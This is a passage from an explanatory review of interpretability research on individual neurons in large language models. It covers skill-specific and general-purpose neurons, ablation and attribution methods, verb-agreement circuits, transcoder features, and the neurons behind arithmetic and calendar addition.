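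Swapping activations removes information and also supplies evidence for the wrong answer. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the researchers also tried replacing activations with zeros or averages. The loss within formal reasoning fell from 32.9 points with swapping to 6.2 with zeros and 8.0 with averages. Within physical reasoning, it fell from 14.9 points to 3.7 and 1.8. These losses are still several times larger than those in other domains, which were mostly below one point, so the results still support the claim that the neurons are specific to their domain. The evidence that the neurons are necessary is modest. A model can lose the most important neurons of a related task and still solve most problems, presumably because other neurons carry the same information.

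The apparent separation between domains also depends on how many neurons the researchers select. In the next table, the overlaps are averages over the six models, and the losses are for the same Qwen model, with each domain weighted equally. The values in the column for random lists follow from the size of the lists.

| Neurons selected | Overlap within domains | Overlap between domains | Overlap of random lists | Loss within domains | Loss between domains |
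|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

When each skill's list contains the 0.05% of neurons with the strongest effects, lists overlap more than five times as much within domains as between them. At 5%, they overlap only 1.4 times as much, and ablating the neurons considerably damages performance in other domains. Chance explains little of this smaller difference, since random lists of that size would overlap by only 2.6%. The neurons with the strongest effects are therefore fairly specialised, while many with weaker effects contribute to several domains.

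The researchers illustrate the separation with a question about a rubber band left in a hot car. When they zeroed the top 5% of language neurons, Qwen still reasoned correctly but misspelled a word as "entangment" and wrote broken sentences. When they zeroed the top 5% of physical reasoning neurons instead, it wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions. This is only one question, but it shows the kind of damage expected if the two skills use different neurons, which an accuracy score alone cannot show.

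### GPT-2 and the wording of the prompts

Tasks in the same domain use similar words. Physical reasoning problems mention objects and materials, and social reasoning problems mention people and feelings. The neurons might therefore separate topics instead of skills.

To test this, the MIT researchers applied the same procedure to the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. This model can represent the meanings of such words but cannot solve most of the problems. It answered both versions correctly on 77% of language pairs but on 3% to 9% of pairs in the three reasoning domains. The overlap was still 2.7 times as high within domains as between them. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6 and was barely significant. The researchers conclude that the separation appears only when a model can do the tasks.

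GPT-2's failures suggest another explanation. Its scores on reasoning are far below the 25% expected from guessing because it usually ranks the same answer higher for both versions of a problem. Changing the problem therefore barely affects the output, which leaves attribution patching little to measure and would make any organisation GPT-2 might have hard to see. The contrast with the large models is also less stark than the paper suggests. The standardised effect size is 0.37 for GPT-2 and at least 0.68 for the others, although the paper calls GPT-2's effect an order of magnitude weaker. Running the procedure on large models, with pairs they get wrong, would be a closer comparison.

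The researchers also clustered the tasks by the similarity of their prompts, using four measures. The best measure used SBERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors by meaning. Its clusters matched the domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.39, compared with 0.78 for clusters based on neuron overlap. In a regression, two tasks from the same domain shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts predicted, with all four measures. This extra overlap was between 0.38 and 0.47 standard deviations with the three cruder measures, but only 0.14 with SBERT. A better measure of meaning might reduce it further.

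All four measures compare only the prompts, but the score depends on the logits of two particular answers. Neurons that make a model write one number instead of another could therefore appear on the list for every arithmetic task, whether or not they do any adding. These neurons could not explain all the overlap within formal reasoning, because it also includes logic problems with the answers "Yes" and "No". Controlling for the similarity of the answers would show how much of it they explain.

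### Keystone neurons

Ji and colleagues searched for neurons that are highly active whatever the task, the opposite of skill neurons. They also used a broader definition of "neuron", which covers each row or column of any weight matrix in the attention and feed-forward layers. By this definition, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has 1,245,184 neurons.

They gave each model four prompts, one each for general knowledge, competition mathematics, programming, and mathematics in another language. They averaged the size of each neuron's activation over the tokens of the model's response and kept the neurons that were among the most active in their matrix on all four prompts. They then zeroed more and more of these, starting with the most active, until the model broke down. They call the resulting set "keystone neurons".

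Ablating 30 neurons was enough in the base version of Llama 3.1, while the instruction-tuned version took 90, or 0.0072%. After the ablation, accuracy was zero on all four benchmarks in each of the 19 models, whereas zeroing the same number of random neurons usually did little harm. When the researchers repeated the search with different prompts of the same four kinds, they found largely the same neurons, with overlaps of 74% to 97%.

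Guessing would give 25% on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, because each question has four options, so models that scored zero must have stopped producing answers in a usable form. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, confirms this for most of them. On web text, it rose from 12 to 522 in the instruction-tuned Llama. In Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, however, it rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, although accuracy was also zero. That model could still predict text fairly well, so it had lost something narrower than its whole ability to process language, perhaps the ability to keep a long response on track.

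Ji and colleagues enlarged the set of neurons until a breakdown occurred, so the small size of the set is more surprising than the breakdown. Their controls with random neurons from the same kind of matrix, and with neurons that have large weights, make it unlikely that just any set of this size would cause a breakdown. A comparison with neurons that are equally active, but on only one kind of task, would show whether the keystone neurons' activity on all kinds of task matters. Shilov and colleagues have since reported "always on" neurons in ordinary text as well.

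Keystone neurons don't contradict the separation between domains, because attribution patching would probably miss them. Their activations are high and vary relatively little between prompts, like those of neuron C in the example. The small variations do matter, since the instruction-tuned Llama also failed when Ji and colleagues held the keystone neurons at their average activations. But two versions of a problem that differ in one word would probably produce similar activations in these neurons, so swapping those activations would change little. A model can therefore have specialised neurons for what distinguishes one problem from another and still need general ones to produce any answer.

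### Commonality neurons

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, also looked for neurons behind whole abilities, after finding that existing methods could not reliably locate single facts. When they reworded a factual question, the methods often pointed to different parts of the model. They therefore averaged each neuron's score over many examples from one dataset:

score = average over examples and answer tokens of (a × mean gradient between 0 and a)

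The researchers compute the gradient of the correct token's probability at several points while raising the activation from zero to its actual value a, which gives a more accurate estimate than a single gradient. They select neurons whose average score is far from that of the others, usually 0.1% to 0.3% of all neurons, and call them "commonality neurons".

To check the method, Huang and colleagues split each dataset in half and selected neurons separately on each half. For GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, the two lists shared 96.42% of their neurons in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. This overlap shows that the method is reliable, in that hundreds of similar problems give nearly the same list as hundreds of others. But the overlap would be just as high if the listed neurons were active on every kind of text.

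The overlaps between datasets are more informative about skills. GSM8K and a second collection of mathematics problems shared 92% of their neurons. GSM8K shared 40% with Emotion, a dataset of texts labelled by emotion, and 15% with a programming dataset. Emotion and a set of film reviews are both about sentiment, but they shared only 43%, little more than Emotion shared with the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Huang and colleagues explain the overlap between Emotion and GSM8K by abilities that both tasks require, such as understanding language and answering multiple-choice questions.

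Their ablations also show little specificity. Erasing the neurons for mathematics lowered the score on Emotion by 16 points and on film reviews by 37. Erasing the neurons for Emotion lowered the same scores by 14 and 36 points. The effect of erasing either set on mathematics is unknown, because the model scored 0% on GSM8K to begin with.

In another test, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned only the selected neurons. Training the GSM8K neurons on mathematics raised accuracy on GSM8K by 25 points, but training the Emotion neurons on emotions raised it by 24. Accuracy started at zero, so both results are about what a model would get by guessing among four options. The training may only have taught the model to answer in the expected format. Training a set of neurons can also improve a skill even if the set is not specific to that skill. Ji and colleagues trained only the keystone neurons to recognise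 unsafe requests and raised the accuracy of the instruction-tuned Llama from 71.5% to 82.8%.

The different scores largely explain why Huang and colleagues found so much more overlap than the MIT researchers did. The 40% overlap between mathematics and emotions corresponds to a Jaccard index of about 24%, higher than the average of 12.9% for tasks from the same domain in the MIT study. Huang and colleagues compare each activation with zero, so neuron C would have a high score. They also use the probability of the correct token among all tokens in the vocabulary, so a neuron scores higher if it helps the model produce a number or option letter, even if it does not help choose the right one.

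### Neurons that help and neurons that hurt

The important neurons described so far are those that support the correct answer to a task. In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) also looked for neurons that work against the correct answer. They studied three models with 7 or 13 billion parameters on four tasks: recognising names, finding phrases, judging sentiment and answering commonsense questions.

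They turned every example into a multiple-choice question and asked it three times with the options in different orders, to reduce the effect of lucky guesses. Their score resembles that of Huang and colleagues but uses the probability of the correct option relative to the other three, so a neuron that raises the probability of all four options equally scores near zero. They discarded neurons that were among the most helpful on some examples and the most harmful on others. From the rest, they chose 100 "good" and 100 "bad" neurons per task, using only five examples.

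In Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, zeroing good neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 42% of its original value. Doubling the activations of bad neurons lowered it by 45%, and combining the two lowered it by 51%. The opposite combination, doubling good neurons and zeroing bad ones, raised accuracy by 17%. Each intervention changed 100 neurons, or 0.03% of the total. The advantage of mixing is hard to judge because the researchers tried many proportions of good and bad neurons and reported the best result. If these included sets of only good or only bad neurons, as the description suggests, the best mixture could not have done worse than either. This selection does not affect the 45% drop from bad neurons alone.

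Li and colleagues found some neurons in the sets for all four tasks, and intervening on these shared neurons affected all the tasks similarly. When they removed the shared neurons from the sets and tried to lower performance by zeroing and doubling the rest, they mainly affected the task each set was selected for. Attempts to raise performance were less specific and sometimes improved other tasks too.

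Li and colleagues also found neurons that help with one task and hurt another, which complicates any measure of overlap. The MIT researchers kept only neurons with positive scores, so they would count a neuron that supports the right answer in logic and the wrong one in social reasoning as belonging to logic alone, even though it affects both tasks. Comparing the lists first with signed scores and then with absolute values would show how common such neurons are in larger models.

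### From one example to the next

A list of neurons for a task is an average over many examples, and the model may use different neurons on each. Li and Subramani tested this with circuits, sets of a model's parts that together produce a behaviour. They used six tasks, including addition, simple logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the top 10% of units. The task's circuit consists of the units selected in at least half of the examples. They then measured how much of a single example's selection belongs to the task's circuit:

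reuse = units in both the example's selection and the task's circuit / units in the example's selection

Median reuse was 88.6% when the units were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, but 3.9% when they were single neurons. In a model with 229,376 neurons, an example's selection contains about 22,900 neurons. At 3.9% reuse, about 900 of them belong to the task's circuit, and the other 22,000 vary from example to example.

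Neuron circuits, however, were more specific to their tasks than circuits of heads and blocks. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit when the circuits were made of heads and blocks, but by 29.4 points more when they were made of neurons. The neuron circuits of different tasks shared almost no neurons, except for those of two sets of science questions from the same benchmark. A second attribution method gave similar results, with differences of 5.4 points for heads and blocks and 26.8 points for neurons.

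This supports the finding that different skills use different neurons, using other models and tasks and with activations replaced by zeros. The one exception among the six tasks used sentences such as those in which a model must work out who received an object. Ablating the neuron circuit had no effect on accuracy for that task.

The low reuse is compatible with the 96.42% overlap between the two halves of GSM8K, because a task can have a stable list of important neurons even though any one problem depends on only some of them. Suppose a neuron has a strong effect on one fifth of all mathematics problems and none on the rest. Its average effect over 800 problems will be nearly the same in both halves, so it can appear on both lists. But it will be selected in fewer than half of the individual examples.

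Units smaller than neurons may not separate skills any better. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis in one model with sparse autoencoder features, which were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

### How far the results conflict

The table lists the main differences between the studies.

| Study | Units | A unit scores highly if | Share selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | entries of a token's vector | it responds more in one condition than in the other | up to 1% |
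| *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* | feed-forward neurons | it carries the difference between two versions of a problem to the answer | 0.1% |
| Ji and colleagues | rows and columns of any weight matrix | it is highly active on four kinds of prompt | mostly below 0.2% |
| Huang and colleagues | feed-forward neurons | it affects the correct token, compared with an activation of zero | 0.1% to 0.3% |
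| Li and colleagues | feed-forward neurons | it affects the correct option relative to the others | 100 good and 100 bad neurons |
| Li and Subramani | feed-forward neurons, or heads and blocks | it carries the difference between two versions in many examples | 10% per example |

The two studies that compare versions of a problem find specialised neurons. Those that look for high activation, or compare activations with zero, also find general ones. One would expect this if models have both kinds. Li and colleagues found both with a single method, and the MIT study also suggests that both exist, because the overlap between domains grows as more neurons are selected.

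The findings about language look harder to reconcile, but the two studies ablate different kinds of units and use different contrasts to find them. Ablating the language units of AlKhamissi and colleagues makes a model useless for every task, while ablating the MIT study's language neurons lowers scores in other domains by half a point. The units of AlKhamissi and colleagues are entries of a token's vector. Each entry contains contributions from many neurons and attention heads, so removing it affects all of them. The MIT study's language tasks test points of grammar and vocabulary that a model can get wrong and still understand a question, so its language neurons are closer to neurons for grammatical agreement than to a system for understanding text.

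Some of the separation between skills comes from the use of paired, similar inputs. Comparing them is designed to cancel out whatever both versions require, including much of the reading, the recall of facts and the preparation of an answer. If two skills differ mainly in their last steps and share everything else, the method will still report mostly different neurons. In one task, the model must say which is easier to stack, a bottle or a brick, and in the alternative version it must say which is harder. Both versions require the same knowledge about bottles and bricks, so neurons that supply it may have low scores, while neurons that distinguish "easier" from "harder" have high ones.

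Other pairs differ too much. Seven of the nine physical tasks and three of the nine social ones replace the whole scenario. For example, a flashlight pointed at charcoal becomes a flashlight pointed at a steel knife, and a party without guests becomes a view of the northern lights. The selected neurons could then respond to the materials or events themselves. These ten tasks also all put two solved examples before the question, which could add to the overlap within and between the two domains.

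The design does not force neurons for arithmetic to affect programs and logic more than they affect physical or social problems, so the separation is not merely an artefact of the design. But the experiments do not fully separate a skill from its usual topic and answers. Researchers could do so by testing different skills in the same setting and the same skill in different settings. For example, "The chain in the pool" should be followed by "sinks" and "The chains in the pool" by "sink", which tests grammar in a physical setting. Replacing "chain" with "cork" changes the correct answer from "sinks" to "floats", which tests physics in the same setting. If the neurons for the grammar test matched those for other agreement tasks, and the neurons for the physics test matched those for other physical tasks, the topic could not explain the separation.

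## Neurons behind grammar and arithmetic, ranked by their effect on the answer

Comparing lists of neurons can show whether two skills are separate, but not how a model performs either of them. To study verb agreement and addition more closely, researchers selected neurons by their effect on the answer and tested them by ablation. For addition, they also reconstructed much of the calculation. Most of this work used Llama models with 8 billion parameters, which have 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each.

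### Faithfulness and completeness

Arora and colleagues look for circuits, which they define as nodes and the connections between them. A node is one neuron at one token position, so a neuron that matters at two positions counts as two nodes. To run a circuit alone, they set every other node to its average activation over a dataset, a method called mean ablation.

The researchers' main test uses a standard set of sentence pairs for verb agreement. The easiest pairs are like "The parents" and "The parent". Harder ones have a misleading noun near the verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete", not "managers". For each of four sentence types, the researchers used 300 pairs to select neurons and 40 others to test them.

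They measure performance, m, as the logit of the right verb form minus the logit of the wrong one, averaged over the test sentences. Let M be the intact model and ∅ the model with all nodes ablated. A circuit C then has two scores:

faithfulness = (m(C alone) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M without C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Suppose m is 4.0 in the intact model and 0.2 with every node ablated. If m is 3.6 when only the circuit remains, faithfulness is 3.4 / 3.8, or 0.89. If m is 0.5 when only the circuit is ablated, completeness is 0.3 / 3.8, or 0.08. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0.

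Faithfulness measures how close a circuit is to being sufficient for a task, and completeness measures how close it is to being necessary. A circuit can score well on one and badly on the other. For example, a faithful circuit can score badly on completeness if other neurons compensate when researchers ablate it. When a circuit contains only neurons, researchers leave attention intact in both tests.

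### Integrated gradients and RelP

To select the nodes, researchers estimate each one's effect. Attribution patching bases this estimate on the gradient at a single point, which can be badly misleading. Suppose increasing a neuron's activation from 0 to 1 raises m by 3, and increasing it further has no effect. Its activation is 4 on "The parents" and 0 on "The parent". The gradient at 4 is zero, so the neuron's score is zero, even though changing its activation from 4 to 0 would lower m by 3.

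Like the score of Huang and colleagues, integrated gradients reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over n steps, here between the activation a′ on the alternative sentence and the activation a on the original:

score = (a − a′) × (1/n) × the sum, for i = 1 to n, of ∂m/∂a at a′ + (i/n)(a − a′)

With ten steps, the gradient in the example is 3 at activations of 0.4 and 0.8, and zero at the other eight. The average gradient is 0.6, so the score is 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, much closer to the true effect of 3. But the method requires ten gradient calculations instead of one, and its result is still approximate.

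*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) proposed relevance patching, which needs only one such calculation. The method leaves the model's output unchanged but replaces the ordinary gradient with the gradient of a simplified model. For example, SiLU(z) equals z times the factor 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and the method treats this factor as a constant. It does the same with the attention weights and the number by which the model divides each token's vector to normalise it.

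A gated neuron multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, so multiplying the input by the gradient counts the neuron's activation twice. The neuron in the first section had a gate value of 2 and an activation of 3.52. With the SiLU factor fixed at 0.88, its activation is 0.88 × (g · x) × (u · x). Multiplying the input by the gradient of this product gives 7.04, because each of the two factors contributes the full 3.52. RelP therefore halves the gradient at such products. Otherwise, the scores would double with every gated layer on the way back through the network.

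Rezaei Jafari and colleagues checked the estimates against real patching, using sentences in which the model must work out who received an object. For the outputs of whole feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the real effects was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching. But when Arora and colleagues used RelP to select connections between attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks in Llama, it did no better on average than attribution patching. Over five tasks, both methods had an average error of 0.08, compared with 0.74 for random selection.

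### About 200 neurons for verb agreement

Arora and colleagues first tested which units to use as the nodes of a circuit. Earlier comparisons with SAEs had used the feed-forward layer's output, a vector of 4,096 entries. They instead used the 14,336 activations before the down-projection, which applies the output weights. Circuits made of these activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of output entries.

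The down-projection explains why, because a single neuron changes nearly all 4,096 entries of the output, and each entry contains contributions from all 14,336 neurons. To keep one neuron's contribution, a circuit of output entries would have to include most of the vector, which also contains parts of every other neuron's contribution. The non-linear function is also applied to each neuron separately, but not to the entries of the output. The attribution scores fit this explanation, because a few activations had much more extreme scores than the rest. The highest-scoring output entries were also concentrated in the last two layers, while the highest-scoring neurons came from all depths.

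With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. RelP removed this difference, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. That is less than 0.01% of the roughly 2.3 million nodes in a five-word sentence such as "The secretaries near the cars".

The results were similar in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Neurons also have a practical advantage over SAEs. An SAE only approximates a layer's output, so a circuit of SAE features may need an extra node for the error. But the comparison covers only one grammatical skill and two public collections of SAEs, so it does not establish that neurons are as good as SAE features for other behaviours.

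The circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars" has a plausible structure. At "secretaries" and "near", it mostly contains middle-layer neurons that respond to whether a noun is singular or plural. One in layer 17, for example, responds to plural nouns in several languages. At "cars", it mostly contains late-layer neurons that help choose the verb form. Because "cars" is the same in both versions of the sentence, any difference there must have come from the subject through attention.

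### Selecting neurons without pairs

Because natural sentences rarely come in pairs, Arora and colleagues repeated the selection using only the original sentences. They replaced the activation on the alternative sentence with zero, so the RelP score became

score = a × ∂m/∂a

where the gradient again comes from the simplified model. Neurons still gave considerably smaller circuits than the other kinds of node, and RelP needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients.

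Neurons that are equally active on both versions of a sentence, which score zero in the paired method, could have ranked above those that track singular and plural. One likely reason they did not is that m still compares the two verb forms, and this contrast between outputs partly replaces the earlier contrast between sentences.

Mean ablation also makes the test easier for a circuit to pass. The sentences share a template, so a neuron with the same activation on all of them keeps that activation when the researchers replace it with the average. A circuit can leave out such a neuron without performing worse, even if the model's answer depends on it. Replacing activations with zero removes this advantage, and the overall findings still held.

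The experiment shows that finding a sparse circuit does not require a matched sentence, which is a step towards using natural text. But the sentences still come from templates, and the researchers must know which two verb forms to compare. For a sentence from a web page, they would have to choose the alternative token or use a measure that does not need one.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 questions that require an intermediate step. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", for example, the model has to connect Dallas with Texas and Texas with Austin. The researchers scored neurons by their contribution to the sum of the five highest logits. This measure is easier to apply because it doesn't need a wrong answer for comparison. But it is less selective, because a neuron that raises every logit equally increases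 the sum without changing any probability.

They also excluded 12 neurons by hand because the neurons appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many positions. Three of the 12 are among the "always on" neurons that Shilov and colleagues found in ordinary text, so methods without pairs do pick up general-purpose neurons.

For the Dallas question, 257 neurons each contributed at least 0.5% of the total. Using automatic descriptions of what each neuron responds to, the researchers picked out 23 and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues had found the same groups in another model in 2025, using learned features instead of neurons.

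The researchers then steered each group by multiplying its activations by a constant between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, all except the "state" group. For example, when they suppressed the two "Texas" neurons, the model named the capital of a different state, as expected if these neurons represent the intermediate step.

A single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 had a consistent effect across all 50 questions. Changing its activation alone switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases, for instance from "Austin" to "Texas". This is stronger evidence than the results for the six groups, where the researchers picked the neurons by hand and chose the steering strength to suit one question. The neuron also affects a step that many questions share, whereas a "Texas" neuron is closer to a fact than to a skill.

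### Transcoder features that match neurons

Researchers who trace circuits often use transcoders, separately trained networks that predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input using many rarely active features. Shabalin and Piotrowski (October 2026) reported in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that many of these features are near copies of single neurons. They call a feature a neuron feature if the directions it reads from and writes to both have cosine similarities above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron.

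In 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features were a minority of all features but were active much more often than the rest. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, they accounted for 58% of feature activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained transcoders twice from different random starting values, since a feature that reflects the model should appear both times. In one Gemma layer, a transcoder with about 32,000 features had 9,800 with a close match in the second run, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. A transcoder with a million features had only 22,000 with a close match, and slightly under half of these were neuron features.

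Transcoders still reproduce a layer's output more accurately, and they have features for specific two-word phrases. In a test with 1,500 phrases, the best transcoder feature responded to the right phrase 76% of the time, while the best single neuron almost never did. This agrees with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that models spread compound words over several neurons. Neuron features are also much rarer in early layers. The case for studying neurons directly is therefore strongest in the second half of a model, which also contains most of the known arithmetic neurons.

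### Arithmetic as a collection of rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether models calculate by a general procedure or recall memorised answers. They studied four models, including the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, on short problems such as "226 − 68 =". They used only problems that a model answered correctly and in which every number was a single token.

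To measure a neuron's effect, researchers replaced its activation with the one from another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and recorded how the probabilities of the two problems' answers changed. Attribution patching only estimates the effect of this intervention. In the smaller Llama, about 200 neurons in each of the upper 16 layers (3,200 in total, or 1.5% of the neurons in those layers) were enough to recover most of the performance on one operation. Roughly 45% of the neurons important for each operation were unique to it.

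The researchers then plotted each neuron's activation for all pairs of numbers. Many neurons followed a simple rule, which the researchers call a heuristic. A neuron in layer 24, for instance, is highly active on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and its output weights raise the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to only one of the two numbers, for example when it is even or within a certain range.

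Several such rules together can solve a problem that none of them can solve alone. For 226 − 68, the layer-24 neuron boosts all numbers from 150 to 180. If other neurons boost numbers ending in 8, then 158, 168 and 178 get both boosts. Another neuron that boosts results between 140 and 160 would put 158 ahead. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules add up in no particular order.

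They assigned a neuron to a heuristic if the problems that activated it overlapped sufficiently with those the heuristic predicts. This method classified 91% of the important neurons. Ablating all the neurons of one heuristic reduced accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less on average. The model still answered many of the affected problems correctly, which makes sense if each answer depends on several heuristics.

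In a second test, the researchers chose neurons separately for each problem, using only the heuristics that should apply to it. Ablating these neurons reduced accuracy much more than ablating the same number of neurons from other arithmetic heuristics. In Pythia, ablating 25 neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero. Because the control neurons were also important for arithmetic, the result supports the specific roles the researchers assigned to the neurons.

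The account explains the model's mistakes less well. Problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, so the mistakes don't seem to come from too few rules applying. The neurons' combined support for the correct answer was only slightly weaker on the problems it got wrong.

### The same neurons for numbers, months and hours

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied a wider range of questions in Llama 3.1. Besides sums such as "6+8=", they asked which month comes six months after August, which day comes three days after Friday, and what time it will be four hours after 18:00. Llama turns the month into a number, adds as usual, and converts the sum back, rather than moving around a circle of 12 months or 7 days. August is month 8, so six months later is 14, which becomes February.

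The researchers showed this by moving information between questions. For each task, they trained a method to find a small set of directions in the last token's vector along which swapping components changed the answer as predicted. When they transferred these components after layer 18 from "6+8=" to a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they transferred them from a question about six months after August to an addition prompt, the model gave 14 or, oddly, 114 in over 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month.

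The experiment also helps locate errors. The model gives the wrong month when asked what comes twenty months after October. But transferring the components from month questions it got wrong into an addition prompt produced the correct sum in 63% of cases. In many of these cases, then, the model added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

To find the neurons responsible, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each layer-18 neuron's output vector d lies within the directions for the sum:

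share = length of the part of d within these directions / length of d

A random vector would have a share of about 0.06, since there are 16 such directions among 4,096 dimensions. For addition, 28 neurons had a share above 0.4, a threshold the researchers chose by eye. All but one of the neurons they selected in the same way for months, weekdays and hours were among these 28.

The 28 neurons form groups whose activations rise and fall periodically with the sum. The periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers but not a cycle of 7 days or 12 months. For each period T, the group represents a number n by the angle 360° × n/T, like the position of a hand on a clock with T hours. For four hours after 18:00, the positions are as follows:

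| Period | Position of 18 | Position of 4 | Position of the sum | Numbers from 0 to 99 that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | all even numbers |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2, 7, 12, 17, 22 and so on |
| 10 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2, 12, 22, 32 and so on |
| 20 | 18 | 4 | 2 | 2, 22, 42, 62, 82 |
| 50 | 18 | 4 | 22 | 22, 72 |

Only 22 fits every row. The short periods rule out nearby numbers such as 21 and 23, and the long periods rule out distant ones such as 72.

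The neurons also have to add the angles, and the multiplication in a gated neuron makes this possible. For two angles A and B,

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

With a period of 10, the angle for 18 is 288° and the angle for 4 is 144°. The formula gives 0.31 × (−0.81) − (−0.95) × 0.59 ≈ 0.31, the cosine of 72°, which is the angle for 22. The real neurons do not compute these terms exactly, but their structure suits the calculation. For questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons read mainly one number through the gate weights g and the other through the weights u. The activations then scale the neurons' output vectors, whose sum points close to the correct angle.

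Later layers turn the sum into an answer such as "22" or "February". Feucht and colleagues did not study how.

Ablation confirmed that the model uses these neurons. The table gives percentage accuracy for intervals of up to one full cycle. The third column gives accuracy with all other neurons in layer 18 set to zero.

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 active in layer 18 | The 28 at zero | Chance |
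|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition up to 100 + 100 | 94.6 | 86.4 | 24.1 | 0.5 |
| Months | 81.3 | 77.8 | 36.8 | 8.3 |
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 | 14.3 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 80.6 | 50.7 | 4.2 |

The neurons are thus necessary for much of the performance and, within layer 18, nearly sufficient. Most of the extra errors in addition involved large numbers, so the threshold probably excluded some neurons with long periods. When the researchers ablated only the two neurons with period 2, the model shifted probability to neighbouring answers, mistaking odd for even.

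Shabalin and Piotrowski obtained nearly the same drop for addition, from 94.3% to 23.6%. They then selected 87 transcoder features by the same rule and removed their contributions, which reduced accuracy to 30.6%. Of these features, 63 closely matched neurons, and removing only those reduced accuracy to 75.2%. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, and the researchers consider them artefacts of training. But removing all 87 reduced accuracy far more than removing the 63 alone, so the 24 may carry a second copy of some of the information.

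### What reuse adds

A neuron that responds during sums might be responding to digits, the plus sign, or the fact that the answer is a number. Questions about months also require addition, but they contain no plus sign, and both the input month and the answer are words. When the same neurons are necessary for both kinds of question, these explanations become much less likely. The studies of separate domains mostly lacked this kind of comparison of one skill across different settings.

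The neurons also mattered when the researchers reworded the questions, though less consistently. For a question about a birthday some months away, accuracy was 50.8% in the intact model, 51.5% with only the 28 neurons active in layer 18, and 34.1% with those 28 set to zero. But for a question about the time of a flight, keeping only the 28 neurons reduced accuracy from 39.5% to 20.3%, slightly more than zeroing them did. For that wording, accuracy evidently also depends on other neurons in the layer.

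Reuse across the four tasks is evidence that the neurons serve addition in general. Because all four tasks involve addition, ablating the neurons on them cannot test whether the neurons also serve other abilities. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* cites earlier experiments in which ablating arithmetic neurons left many other abilities comparatively unaffected, but those experiments did not test this particular set of 28.

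### Separate rules or one calculation

In both accounts of arithmetic, a small share of neurons in the middle and late layers has most of the effect on the answer at the last token. Each neuron supports many possible answers, and the correct answer is the one with the most combined support. Both accounts also include neurons that distinguish odd from even numbers.

Researchers disagree about how organised a model's arithmetic is. Nikankin and colleagues argue that a model applies many memorised rules rather than a general algorithm, and that periodic representations are only part of the mechanism. Feucht and colleagues describe neurons with the same period working together in a single calculation that handles different kinds of question.

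The two groups disagree partly because they measured different things. Nikankin and colleagues looked for any neuron with a large effect, in 16 layers and for four operations, whereas Feucht and colleagues studied only addition and looked for neurons in layer 18 that write to certain directions. Layer 18 may compute the sum, while later neurons, such as the one for results between 150 and 180, help turn it into a token. The same neuron could also fit both descriptions. A neuron with a period of 10 would look like a rule about the last digit, and a neuron with a period of 100 is highly active over a continuous range of sums, much like a neuron for that range. Researchers could check this by applying the rule classification to the 28 neurons.

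Arora and colleagues found signs of both patterns in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1. For each of the ten possible last digits, at least one neuron's attribution score almost perfectly separated sums ending in that digit from other sums. They found no such neurons for remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9, as we would expect if the model uses periods that suit decimal numbers. Neurons for the tens digit were less precise and may track the approximate size of the sum, which is closer to a range rule.

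Both accounts begin with templates that people chose. Nikankin and colleagues also defined the types of rule themselves after looking at activation patterns, and they acknowledge that this may impose human categories on the model. Feucht and colleagues chose questions that call for addition and did not test subtraction, such as asking for the month four months before July. Even the last-digit shortcut, which Zhao and colleagues did not specify in advance, came from benchmark questions. Selecting neurons can take less preparation. Shilov and colleagues scored neurons using only activation times gradient, which can be computed for any text, and recovered between 61% and 93% of the neurons that Feucht and colleagues had found.

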